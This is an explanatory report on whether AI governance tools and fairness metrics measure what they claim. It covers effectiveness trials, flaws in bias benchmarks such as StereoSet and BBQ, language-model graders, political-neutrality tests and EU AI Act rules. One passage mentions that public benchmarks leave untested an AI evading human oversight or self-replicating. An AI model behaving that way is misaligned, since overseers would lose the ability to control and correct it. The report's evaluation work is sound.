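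In 2026, SHAP and LIME were still in the OECD's catalogue, without warnings about their known weaknesses. The SHAP entry describes the method as "theoretically sound", which is true of its mathematics but does not show that it suits a given purpose. The LIME entry goes further and claims that the method can accurately capture how a model reached a particular decision. The two entries also give identical figures for citations and for two measures of popularity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. At least one set was probably copied by mistake, because a separate OECD entry for SHAP gives much higher popularity figures.

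The catalogue is unclear about who checks its entries. Its OECD information page says that the Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer on the same page says that the OECD has not vetted the tools. The OECD disclosures also state that the organisation doesn't independently verify the validity of what contributors submit. Software adds some entries automatically when it finds GitHub code that ranks in roughly the top 10% for popularity. Popularity is a poor proxy for validity, especially for SHAP and LIME, whose wide use was part of the Forum's concern.

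Singapore has changed its guidance more. The AI Verify Foundation released an updated testing framework on 29 May 2025, in which it now warns that it may be impossible to explain how an opaque model reached a particular decision. It asks companies to prefer models that are easier to interpret, and to record their reasons and the risks if they choose something else. For traditional AI, though, it still asks them to calculate how much each feature contributes. The Foundation says that Veritas, which the Forum had also flagged, now works with AI Verify's software.

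That software still includes SHAP, and its design limits what a company can learn from it. By default, the AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox* reports average credits across a dataset, which may help with debugging. Its other setting explains a single case chosen at random, so a bank can't use it to answer a particular applicant. The instructions give 25 as an example of how many records to test. If a model treats 4% of people differently, a random sample of 25 will include none of them about 36% of the time.

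## How can one tell whether a governance tool works?

A governance tool can contain sound measures and still make no difference to the systems people build. Someone who says a tool "works" may mean that people can use it (*usability*), that they do use it (*adoption*), or that using it produces the intended result (*effectiveness*). For example, a standard form for documenting datasets is meant to stop developers from training models on unsuitable data. Developers might find the form easy to fill in, and thousands might do so, without anyone reading it before choosing a dataset.

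Only effectiveness concerns the policy goal. It is a claim about cause and effect, so an evaluator has to compare what happened with the tool to what would have happened without it. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) also distinguishes effectiveness from *efficacy*, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions. A data scientist who uses a toolkit to spot a biased model in a laboratory exercise may still fail to persuade a manager at work to delay a launch.

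### What evaluators usually test

Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools for responsible AI, most of which would count as governance tools. The evaluations were mainly small usability studies. Researchers ran workshops, worked through examples, or asked people to think aloud while they used the tool. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of those called it "initial effectiveness", one after trying a workshop guide in a classroom and the other after a series of pilot workshops.

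The test conditions often differed from ordinary work. Participants tended to use the tool alone, although teams build most AI systems. Some evaluators recruited participants only from the technology company where they worked, and four publications used the COMPAS data for their exercises. Such tests are a reasonable way to learn whether people can read a chart, but they can't show whether a company will change a product because of the tool.

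Ease of use can conflict with effectiveness, because many of these tools aim to make developers stop and rethink, which takes time. One publication in the review compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saved effort but might leave users understanding less.

Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from 145 eligible ones, so the sample is not representative. They searched in late 2022 for public documents in English. Companies may have run better evaluations and kept them private, though a government choosing a tool can't rely on evidence it hasn't seen.

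A larger review, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, covered 226 tools. For 82 of them (36.3%), it found some evidence that the creators had checked usability or effectiveness. (The paper gives the number without such evidence as 151, but 226 − 82 is 144.)

Even the 36.3% figure is generous, because a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's code was enough to count. Model cards, which are short documents describing a model's intended uses and performance, counted because of two hypothetical examples. Kuehnert and colleagues point to later research which found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy can lead people to overlook other harms, a problem the two examples had not revealed.

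The count may be too strict in one respect, because it leaves out tests that outsiders published later. Its reliability is also uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled some of the tools independently and report close agreement on who each tool was for and which stage of development it addressed, but they don't report how often they agreed on whether a tool had been validated. Still, the share of tools with real evidence of effectiveness is probably far below 36.3%.

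### Why wider use is weak evidence

Adoption of fairness toolkits seems to be growing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In studies from before 2022, many participants had never heard of these toolkits, while in those published since 2023, many were already using them.

Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews can show how people use a tool and why they abandon it, but not what would have happened without it. More than 120 of the papers found that even staff assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the metrics they had picked, yet a survey of adoption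 would have counted them as users.

Asking users whether a tool helped is unreliable because they can misjudge its effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether each task allowed AI tools. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually increased their time by 19%. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up programming now. But if experienced people can be so wrong about their own working time, their opinion on whether a checklist prevented discrimination deserves much less weight than a measurement.

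### Counting forms, documents and trained staff

Organisations often report activity as a sign of success because activity is easy to count. But each of the usual counts leaves out something important if the goal is fewer harmful systems.

| Measure | What it leaves out | How it can rise while harm does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments completed | Whether the answers are true and anyone acts on them | Staff copy the answers from an earlier form |
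| Documents published | Whether they are accurate and anyone uses them | An agency documents harmless systems first |
| Staff trained | Whether they apply the training and have the authority to do so | A company makes everyone take a short online course |

In 2026, for example, the New York State Comptroller found that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on overseeing its own use of AI. The city still had no complete list of its AI tools, relied on agencies to report what they used, and carried out some risk assessments voluntarily. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had "a record number of algorithmic tools documented" (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

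A rise in the number of documented AI tools may well reflect better documentation, but it may also reflect greater use of AI. Suppose a hypothetical city documents 40 of its 50 tools one year and 60 of its 120 tools the next. The number of documented tools rises by half, while the documented share falls from 80% to 50%. Neither figure shows whether any tool has become safer.

Counts also change behaviour when people's jobs depend on them. Deng and colleagues cite companies where producing good documentation has become part of some employees' performance targets. The targets keep staff doing a laborious task they used to neglect, but also give them a reason to write whatever will satisfy a reviewer. Practitioners in several studies feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

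For training, there is experimental evidence. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 engineers write algorithms to predict people's maths performance from details on a job application. The researchers then checked the predictions for 20,000 people whose real test results they knew. They had randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- one received training data from a representative sample;
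- one received data that left out some kinds of people, as real hiring data often do;
- one received the same flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- one received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the flaw.

Most of the bias came from the flawed data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and those who didn't produced worse algorithms than engineers who had received only the reminder. A company that counted how many people had received guidance would have recorded the whole fourth group as a success.

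Most of the engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment wrote the algorithm as graded homework for a university course, so the experiment is closer to a test of efficacy than of effectiveness. Its great strength is that the researchers measured bias in the finished algorithms instead of asking the engineers what they had learned.

### How to test an impact assessment

Suppose a government wants to know whether an impact assessment like Canada's leads to fewer harmful systems. Berman and colleagues recommend starting with a *theory of change*, a list of the steps by which the tool could achieve its goal. For the assessment to work, staff have to notice a problem while completing it, managers have to act, and the change they make has to fix the problem. Any of these steps can fail even if staff complete every assessment. If staff notice 60% of serious faults, managers act on half of those,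 and half of the changes succeed, the assessment removes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, of the faults. If 20% of systems would otherwise have a serious fault, the assessment lowers that share to 17%.

The government has 30 agencies and can train only ten a year, so it draws lots to decide which start first. Each year an independent team tests a random sample of systems from every agency, including those still waiting. The team looks for serious faults, such as wrongly refusing benefits to people who qualify, and doesn't know which agencies use the assessment. The table shows invented results for the share of systems with a serious fault, with bold figures for years in which the agencies used the assessment.

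| Agencies | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that start in year 1 | 20% | **15%** | **11%** | **9%** |
| Ten that start in year 2 | 22% | 20% | **15%** | **11%** |
| Ten that start in year 3 | 18% | 16% | 14% | **9%** |

In year 1 the first ten agencies improved by five points. The other twenty improved too, from an average of 20% to 18%, perhaps because software was getting better everywhere. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

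(15 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −3 percentage points

Statisticians call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assessment, which the lottery makes plausible.

Timing matters because the comparison group shrinks as more agencies adopt the assessment. In year 2, the second ten agencies improved by five points and the last ten, which had not yet adopted it, improved by two, so the estimate is again −3. An analyst who compared the second ten with the first ten would get only −1, because the first ten were still learning to use the assessment and improved by another four points. In year 3, every agency uses it, so no comparison group remains. A government that introduces a tool everywhere at once never has one.

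Even this design may be too small. If the team tests 20 systems per agency each year, the 95% confidence interval for the first year's effect would run from about −12 to +6 points, so the assessment could be very useful or harmful. Distinguishing a three-point effect from zero would take about 190 systems per agency, probably more than most agencies have. The evaluators should also record earlier steps, such as how often an assessment leads an agency to change or drop a system. This is weaker evidence about harm, but if the assessments never lead an agency to change anything, they can't be working as intended.

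### What could mislead the evaluators

If agencies could choose when to start, the most careful would probably go first, and their good results would partly reflect that care. Assigning start dates by lottery prevents this. Waiting agencies could still use the questionnaire early, which would make the effect look smaller, or rush out risky systems before their start date, which would make it look larger.

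Agencies could also change which systems count as AI. Suppose an agency has 100 systems, 20 of them faulty, and decides that ten of the faulty ones aren't AI and need no assessment. Its measured fault rate drops from 20% to about 11% (10 of 90), though no system has changed. The independent team should therefore use its own definition of AI and draw up its own list of systems.

Complaints and reported incidents can rise even when a governance tool reduces harm, because a good assessment may lead staff to find more problems. Counting them is easier than testing systems, but the count can mislead. Suppose an agency has 20 harmful systems and its staff detect 30% of them, or six. After the agency introduces an assessment, it has 15 harmful systems and staff detect 60% of them, or nine. Detections have risen by half, even though the agency has a quarter fewer harmful systems.

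A low count may equally mean that nobody looked properly. The State Comptroller called New York's enforcement of its hiring law "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Finally, developers often revise their tools, and a trial that spans several versions tests a mixture of them. The government could freeze the questionnaire during the trial or record which version each agency used. The result would still apply most directly to agencies like these 30. A start-up with little money and no compliance staff might use the same questionnaire very differently.

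### What education can teach

Education researchers still run trials despite similar difficulties, such as pupils moving between classes, policy changes and teacher strikes. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse to judge these studies by common standards and collect the results for teachers, school leaders and policymakers. Its standards cover problems such as participants dropping out and pupils switching from the comparison class to the class receiving the new teaching method.

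Berman and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could learn from this model. They found no central collection of evaluations for responsible AI tools. The OECD's catalogue helps people find tools, but a clearinghouse would show them what happened when others used a tool. Berman and colleagues also want evaluators to describe who took part and in what setting, so that an agency can judge whether the evidence applies to it.

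In education, tests meant to measure learning can end up measuring skill at taking tests. Similarly, a clearinghouse for AI tools that accepted only one outcome, such as the four-fifths ratio, would favour tools that improve the ratio whether or not they make hiring fairer. Berman and colleagues therefore suggest that the communities AI systems affect should help decide what counts as effective.

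Both reviews acknowledge that tool developers have few resources and that demanding too much evaluation could discourage new ideas. One answer is to ask for more evidence when more depends on the tool. For example, an assessment that a government makes compulsory might need a trial across 30 agencies, while a free list of discussion questions probably would not.

Direct evidence from real projects remains scarce, as some newer proposals acknowledge. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model scores the advice that other AI systems give to professionals. The paper separates the claim that the scores are reliable from the claims that they help institutions oversee AI and that they are associated with real outcomes. In a small test, the model reproduced its scores when run a second time, which is evidence of reliability only. The paper leaves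 the link with outcomes to future research.

New York may soon have a chance to do better, because city law requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and by September the city had budgeted for six positions but announced little else, Route Fifty reported. If the office can't begin with every agency at once, it could choose the order at random and have outsiders test systems at all of the agencies from the start.

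## Can the fairness of generative AI be measured validly?

Generative AI systems produce text or images instead of choosing between a few fixed answers. The usual fairness metrics require a yes-or-no decision and a known set of people, and those based on error rates also require a record of each person's actual outcome. A chatbot that writes free text usually provides none of these.

Suppose a chatbot writes 50 reference letters for Anna and 50 for Tom from identical notes. The chatbot doesn't select or reject anyone, but an auditor can create a yes-or-no outcome by checking each letter for a particular word. Suppose "brilliant" appears in 20 of Tom's letters and 10 of Anna's, a ratio of 0.5 in Tom's favour, while "caring" appears in 30 of Anna's and 15 of Tom's, a ratio of 0.5 in hers. Both ratios are correct, but neither shows whose letters would help more in getting a job. The auditor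 also can't calculate a false positive rate, because there is no correct letter to compare the others with.

It is just as unclear whether the relevant population is the people who use the chatbot or the people it writes about. The result also depends on which requests the auditor tries. If results for men and women differ by 20 points in reference letters and not at all in recipes, the average gap is 2 points when letters make up a tenth of the test and 10 points when they make up half.

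The older metrics still work when someone uses a language model to make a yes-or-no decision, such as shortlisting CVs. For open-ended text, *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) describes three common substitutes. Researchers count which words appear alongside which groups, have a second model compare the texts, or look for words from a prepared list. All three turn text into numbers, but someone first has to decide which differences in the text are harmful.

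### A test item that punishes good English

Early benchmarks tested for bias without having the model generate free text. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both from 2020, consist largely of paired sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal score is 50%.

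In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined these two benchmarks and two others, WinoBias and Winogender, which test how models interpret pronouns. They asked what each benchmark was supposed to measure and whether its sentence pairs and scores measured it. In one of the flawed pairs, one sentence reads "Vince was poor so he had very little money" and the other replaces "poor" with "rich".

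The pair fails as a test of stereotyping. The first sentence doesn't express a stereotype, because having little money is what "poor" means. The second contradicts itself, so a model that processes English well will choose the first. If the benchmark counts that choice as stereotyping, a model that chooses at random will score as fairer than a more capable one.

Other pairs contain spelling mistakes, change several words at once or compare things that aren't comparable, such as an Italian and a spoiled brat. In one pair, both sentences describe most people of a race as violent and differ only in the race they name. A good model should assign both a low probability, but the score records only which one gets the higher probability.

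*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers judged 80% of a sample of its examples valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet, and calls its benchmark substantially more reliable. But a 20% failure rate can still distort the score. Suppose an unbiased model chooses the stereotype in half of 80 valid pairs and in all of 20 faulty pairs like the one about Vince. It will score (40 + 20)/100, or 60%, instead of 50%. With 62 valid pairs and 38 faulty ones, it will score 69%. The real distortion is probably smaller, since some faulty pairs will push the score the other way.

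Even with perfect pairs, a model could reach the ideal score of 50% by preferring the stereotype in every pair about women and in no pair about men, if there were equally many of each. Blodgett and colleagues also question whether a model that prefers stereotypes half the time is a success.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes considerable noise in both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and an effort to clean up the datasets by following the 2021 guidelines.

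### Do newer benchmarks do better?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of the question. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks. The review covers all kinds of benchmarks, including tests of reasoning and programming.

| Practice | Share |
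|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of papers |
| Uses a contested definition | 47.8% of papers with a definition |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% of papers |
| Uses a language model as a judge, at least in part | 17.1% of papers |

Only about 41% of the papers therefore give a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522). Contested definitions are hard to avoid for fairness or harmlessness, and Bean and colleagues recommend that authors state which one they chose. The lack of statistics is harder to excuse. If two models score 80% and 83% on separate random samples of 500 questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference is almost five percentage points, so the ranking may be due to chance.

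The reviewers often disagreed. On a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Bean and colleagues do consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid as a test of school maths, though less clearly as a test of reasoning.

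In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks agree in practice, which a review of papers can't show. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly ranked the models similarly. Those for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content often ranked them less consistently, and some pairs produced nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske's matrix was designed to reveal this pattern, in which the method of measurement affects the results more than the trait being measured.

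The result for BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, matters most for policy because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype about men or because it reasons badly.

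BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. A company can therefore improve its BBQ accuracy by making its model better at reading comprehension, even if the model is no less prejudiced. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies report it less often.

DecodingTrust-Fair has a similar problem. It prompts a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from facts that include the person's race and sex, then compares the share of yes answers between groups. A model that has learned more about real income inequality may produce a larger gap and so score as less fair. Desai and colleagues found that the benchmark's rankings of models were more closely related to those of knowledge benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

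Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because bias may be several different things, and good measures of each need not agree. The analysis also doesn't control for general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. But the main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, so they aren't limited to one generation.

### Three measures of one stereotype

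Like Wallach and colleagues, Truong and colleagues blame many of these failures on researchers who skip the definition. To help evaluators write one, they borrow a principle from political philosophy called *fair equality of chances*, under which people with an equal claim to something should have equal prospects of getting it. In symbols:

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

Here *b* is the benefit or harm, and *F* is its whole distribution, not just its average. The letters *s* and *s*′ stand for different values of what Truong and colleagues call *morally arbitrary* features, which should make no difference, such as sex. The letter *d* stands for *morally decisive* features, which can justify different treatment.

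They apply the scheme to three published ways of measuring stereotypes in generated text.

| Method | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words | Words that set descriptions of one group apart from those of a "dominant" group | Self-descriptions written as a Black woman and as a white woman |
| Counterfactual sentiment | The difference in how positive the text is when one detail changes | Sentences about a friend who is a baker or an accountant |
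| Psycholinguistic norms | The average emotional rating of the words, using psychologists' lists | Stories about a janitor and an office worker |

The evaluator first completes the sentence "We want to measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]." For the janitor example, this could be the share of demeaning portrayals in stories that a homework assistant writes for British pupils. The evaluator then answers three questions.

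1. **What is the harm?** All three methods are supposed to detect stereotyping, but marked words pick up the singling out of a group, while the others pick up positive or negative associations. Their scales can't be compared, and none has a threshold for concern. A sentiment score may also miss patronising praise.
2. **Which features should make no difference?** The methods variously use race, gender, religion, country and occupation, often without explaining the choice. The sentiment method uses ten countries, and its documentation doesn't make clear why those ten.
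3. **Which features can justify a difference?** All three methods assume that none can. But a story about a janitor may be gloomier than one about an office worker because the job involves low pay and long hours.

If occupation is a legitimate reason for a story to be gloomier, the evaluator should compare stories about male and female janitors, not stories about janitors and office workers. An invented set of 200 stories shows how much this matters.

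| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about janitors | 40, of which 24 are gloomy | 20, of which 12 are gloomy |
| Stories about office workers | 60, of which 6 are gloomy | 80, of which 8 are gloomy |
| Gloomy stories overall | 30% | 20% |

Stories about women are gloomy more often overall, but within each job the rate is the same for men and women: 60% for janitors and 10% for office workers. If pupils specified the jobs, the model treats men and women alike. If the model chose the jobs, it made women janitors twice as often as it made men janitors, which is itself a stereotype, and comparing stories only within each job would hide that bias.

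The framework makes such choices visible, but evaluators still have to make them. Truong and colleagues want evaluators to consult the people affected, record their assumptions, and prioritize harms that are common, severe or concentrated in particular groups. They acknowledge that following the steps doesn't guarantee a valid measure. In their case study, they find faults in existing methods, but they haven't tested whether teams that use the framework build better ones.

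### From a score to a harm

Even a well-defined score may have little to do with what happens to people. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics and proposed linking each one to a possible harm, using concepts from safety engineering. An *attribute* is an observable property of the system, and a *criterion* is the limit it should stay within. A *hazard* is a condition in which the attribute is outside that limit, and a *harm* is what people then experience.

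HONEST, which measures the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language, fits the scheme as follows:

| Link | In the example |
|---|---|
| Part of the system | The model's output |
| Attribute | How offensive its completions are |
| Measure | The share that contain offensive language |
| Criterion | A limit on that share, which someone has to choose |
| Hazard | Users may see offensive text |
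| Harm | What users experience when they see it |

Most measures cover only part of this chain. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of measures came with an explicit criterion, and the right criterion depends on the use. Truong and colleagues suggest that offensive output 1% of the time might be acceptable in a general assistant but not in a mental-health service.

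The measures also concentrate on what is easiest to test. Of the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or its output, and few of the 791 measures track a system over time. The collection ended in February 2024 and mainly covers single-application systems, so it may understate more recent work on chatbots. A general-purpose model makes the last link even harder, because the same output can reach a novelist, a child or a recruiter.

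### What counts as politically neutral?

Political neutrality is a quality that people define differently, but the US government has required it of AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

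The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies largely on vendors' documentation and on a way for users to report problems. It doesn't set a benchmark or a pass mark.

Supporters can argue that the government shouldn't buy a model whose developer has built in hidden political preferences. Critics can answer that the order isn't neutral, because it singles out ideas associated with one side. Supporters and critics would therefore count different outputs as biased. The order also forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments, unless users request those judgments or can readily see them. Testing a model's outputs can reveal a slant, but it can't show that anyone intended it.

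Two laboratories published their own tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. A language model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

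That last figure depends heavily on its denominator, because most people use chatbots for things other than politics. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests, each asking for the same kind of work from opposing political positions. A version of Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. It also checked whether answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the tested model refused. In the first published results, it rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%.

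A score of 94% means the model treated 81 pairs unequally. The score is the same whether those pairs split evenly between left and right or all favour one side, although only the second pattern would suggest a consistent slant. Two equally poor answers can also count as even-handed.

Equal treatment can conflict with truthfulness, the order's other principle. Suppose a pair of requests asks for one essay arguing that human activity is warming the planet and another arguing that it isn't. Two equally persuasive essays would look even-handed, though the evidence strongly favours the first. In Truong and colleagues' terms, the strength of the evidence is a morally decisive feature. A dispute over the right level of tax is different, because much of it depends on values.

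Both tests concentrated on American politics. Anthropic's covered single exchanges, so it could miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation. OpenAI's left out answers based on web searches, where the choice of sources matters. Both tests are useful for comparing models on the faults they measure, but an agency that treated either score as proof of neutrality would be adopting its developer's definition of neutrality.

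### Matching benchmarks to the EU AI Act

In 2024, a team from ETH Zurich and partner organisations released COMPL-AI, which turns the EU AI Act's requirements into technical ones and tests language models against them. Its fairness tests draw on BBQ and DecodingTrust. Anyone who uses them as evidence of compliance therefore has to deal with the problems Desai and colleagues found, because a test can be linked to the right legal duty and still measure reasoning or knowledge.

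*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of how much of the law the available tests cover, which compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of model capabilities and tendencies drawn from the Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, 31.2% concerned reliable performance, and everything else accounted for the remaining 7.2%. The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

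The count shows which topics have many public benchmarks, but not whether those benchmarks are good. Thousands of questions about invented facts may be redundant, while one carefully designed experiment might reveal more about self-replication than any number of written questions. Some laboratories and public institutes do run such experiments to test dangerous capabilities. The gap still matters to a regulator who relies on public benchmarks, because a model could score well on nearly all of them without anyone having tested for the risks that worry the regulator most.

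Imperfect tests can still support narrow claims, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue. For instance, a model's accuracy on BBQ is reasonable evidence that it avoids unsupported guesses on similar questions, but much weaker evidence that it meets a legal duty not to discriminate.

### When one model grades another

People can't read millions of chatbot answers, so evaluators increasingly use a language model to grade them. They usually check the grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones. But the agreement rate can mislead when bias is rare. If 5% of answers are biased, a grader that approves everything will agree with a perfect human judge 95% of the time.

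Statisticians therefore correct for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the grader that approves everything, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.95, so κ (kappa) is 0. Caban cites a study in which two human annotators reached a κ of 0.835 with each other. Against human judgement, a single language model reached 0.567, a panel of three models reached 0.432, and software that matched text strings reached 0.049. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban selected, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failures, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

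A grader does most damage to a fairness test when its mistakes differ between groups. Suppose a chatbot gives biased answers to 5% of users in each of two groups, who write in different dialects. The grader catches 80% of the biased answers in both groups. It wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers in group A and 8% in group B, perhaps because it misreads the dialect. The measured rates are:

- group A: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9%
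- group B: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 11.6%

The chatbot seems to treat group B almost twice as badly, though the whole difference comes from the grader. Graders do make such mistakes. Truong and colleagues cite research in which toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content, and Caban cites a study of 60 language varieties which found that how well model judges matched human judges varied systematically by dialect.

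Errors compound when models also write the test questions and simulate users. If the questions cover 70% of a system's biases, the simulated users bring out 80% of those, and the grader recognises 75% of what appears, the test will find only 42% of the biases (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

Caban proposes a general version as a rule of thumb, in which the validity of the whole test is at most the product of the validity of its three stages. Multiplying makes sense for the share of faults found, but a κ of 0.75 doesn't mean that a grader catches 75% of faults. Caban couldn't calculate the total for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined, because none had a suitable figure for the grading stage.

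Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Two independent graders that each miss 25% of biased answers will both miss about 6%. If they make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data, they may both miss the same 25%. Desai and colleagues found signs of a shared effect across benchmarks when they compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether two benchmarks both used a model as judge was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

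Replacing the model with a fixed rule makes the grading repeatable but not necessarily right. In Caban's example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will always accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital. Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. When three psychiatrists rated chatbots' answers on mental health, they agreed so little that Caban takes it as a sign that nobody had defined a good answer precisely enough.

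An auditor who knows how often the grader errs in each group can correct the rates:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For group B, this gives (0.116 − 0.08) / (0.80 − 0.08), or 5%, which is correct. But if the auditor thinks the false alarm rate is 6% instead of 8%, the estimate rises to 7.6%. Estimating the false alarm rate to within two percentage points would take about 700 harmless answers from group B, each checked by people who understand the dialect.

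## How can rules require evidence that a metric is valid?

Checking hundreds of chatbot answers by hand is slow and expensive, and a company with a flattering score has little reason to pay for it unless a rule provides one. New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a ratio but not to show what their software measures. The European Union's AI Act and American guidance address measurement more directly, and Chile addresses it through government purchasing.

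| Provision | Legal force | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Law, in effect since February 2025 | No inferring of emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| AI Act, Article 10(2)(d) | Law, applies to hiring software from 2 December 2027 | Set out assumptions about what the data measure |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, same date | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the metrics |
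| NIST playbook, MEASURE 2.5 | Voluntary guidance | Show that a proxy measures its concept |
| Chile's standard bidding terms | Model contract clauses, since 2022 | Suppliers meet ethical requirements, and the buyer decides which fairness metrics fit |

### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses of AI, which carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. For these systems, the Commission's text of *Article 10*, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires developers to address their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Developers who predicted medical need from medical bills would have to record their assumption that spending reflects need.

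Article 10 requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data measure, but doesn't explicitly require them to show that those assumptions hold. Developers must also assess whether the data are suitable, look for biases and identify gaps, and the data must be relevant to the system's purpose. A regulator could read these duties together as requiring a justification for each proxy, but the text doesn't spell that out.

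The accuracy rule in the European Commission's *Article 15* is easier to satisfy with the wrong metric. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods. The health-care product predicted costs well, so its developers could have reported a good accuracy figure without revealing that it passed over sicker patients.

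Doubts about validity contributed to one ban. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the Act cites, in its preamble, the scientific limitations of systems that infer emotions from biometric data, and that it prohibits such systems in workplaces and schools.

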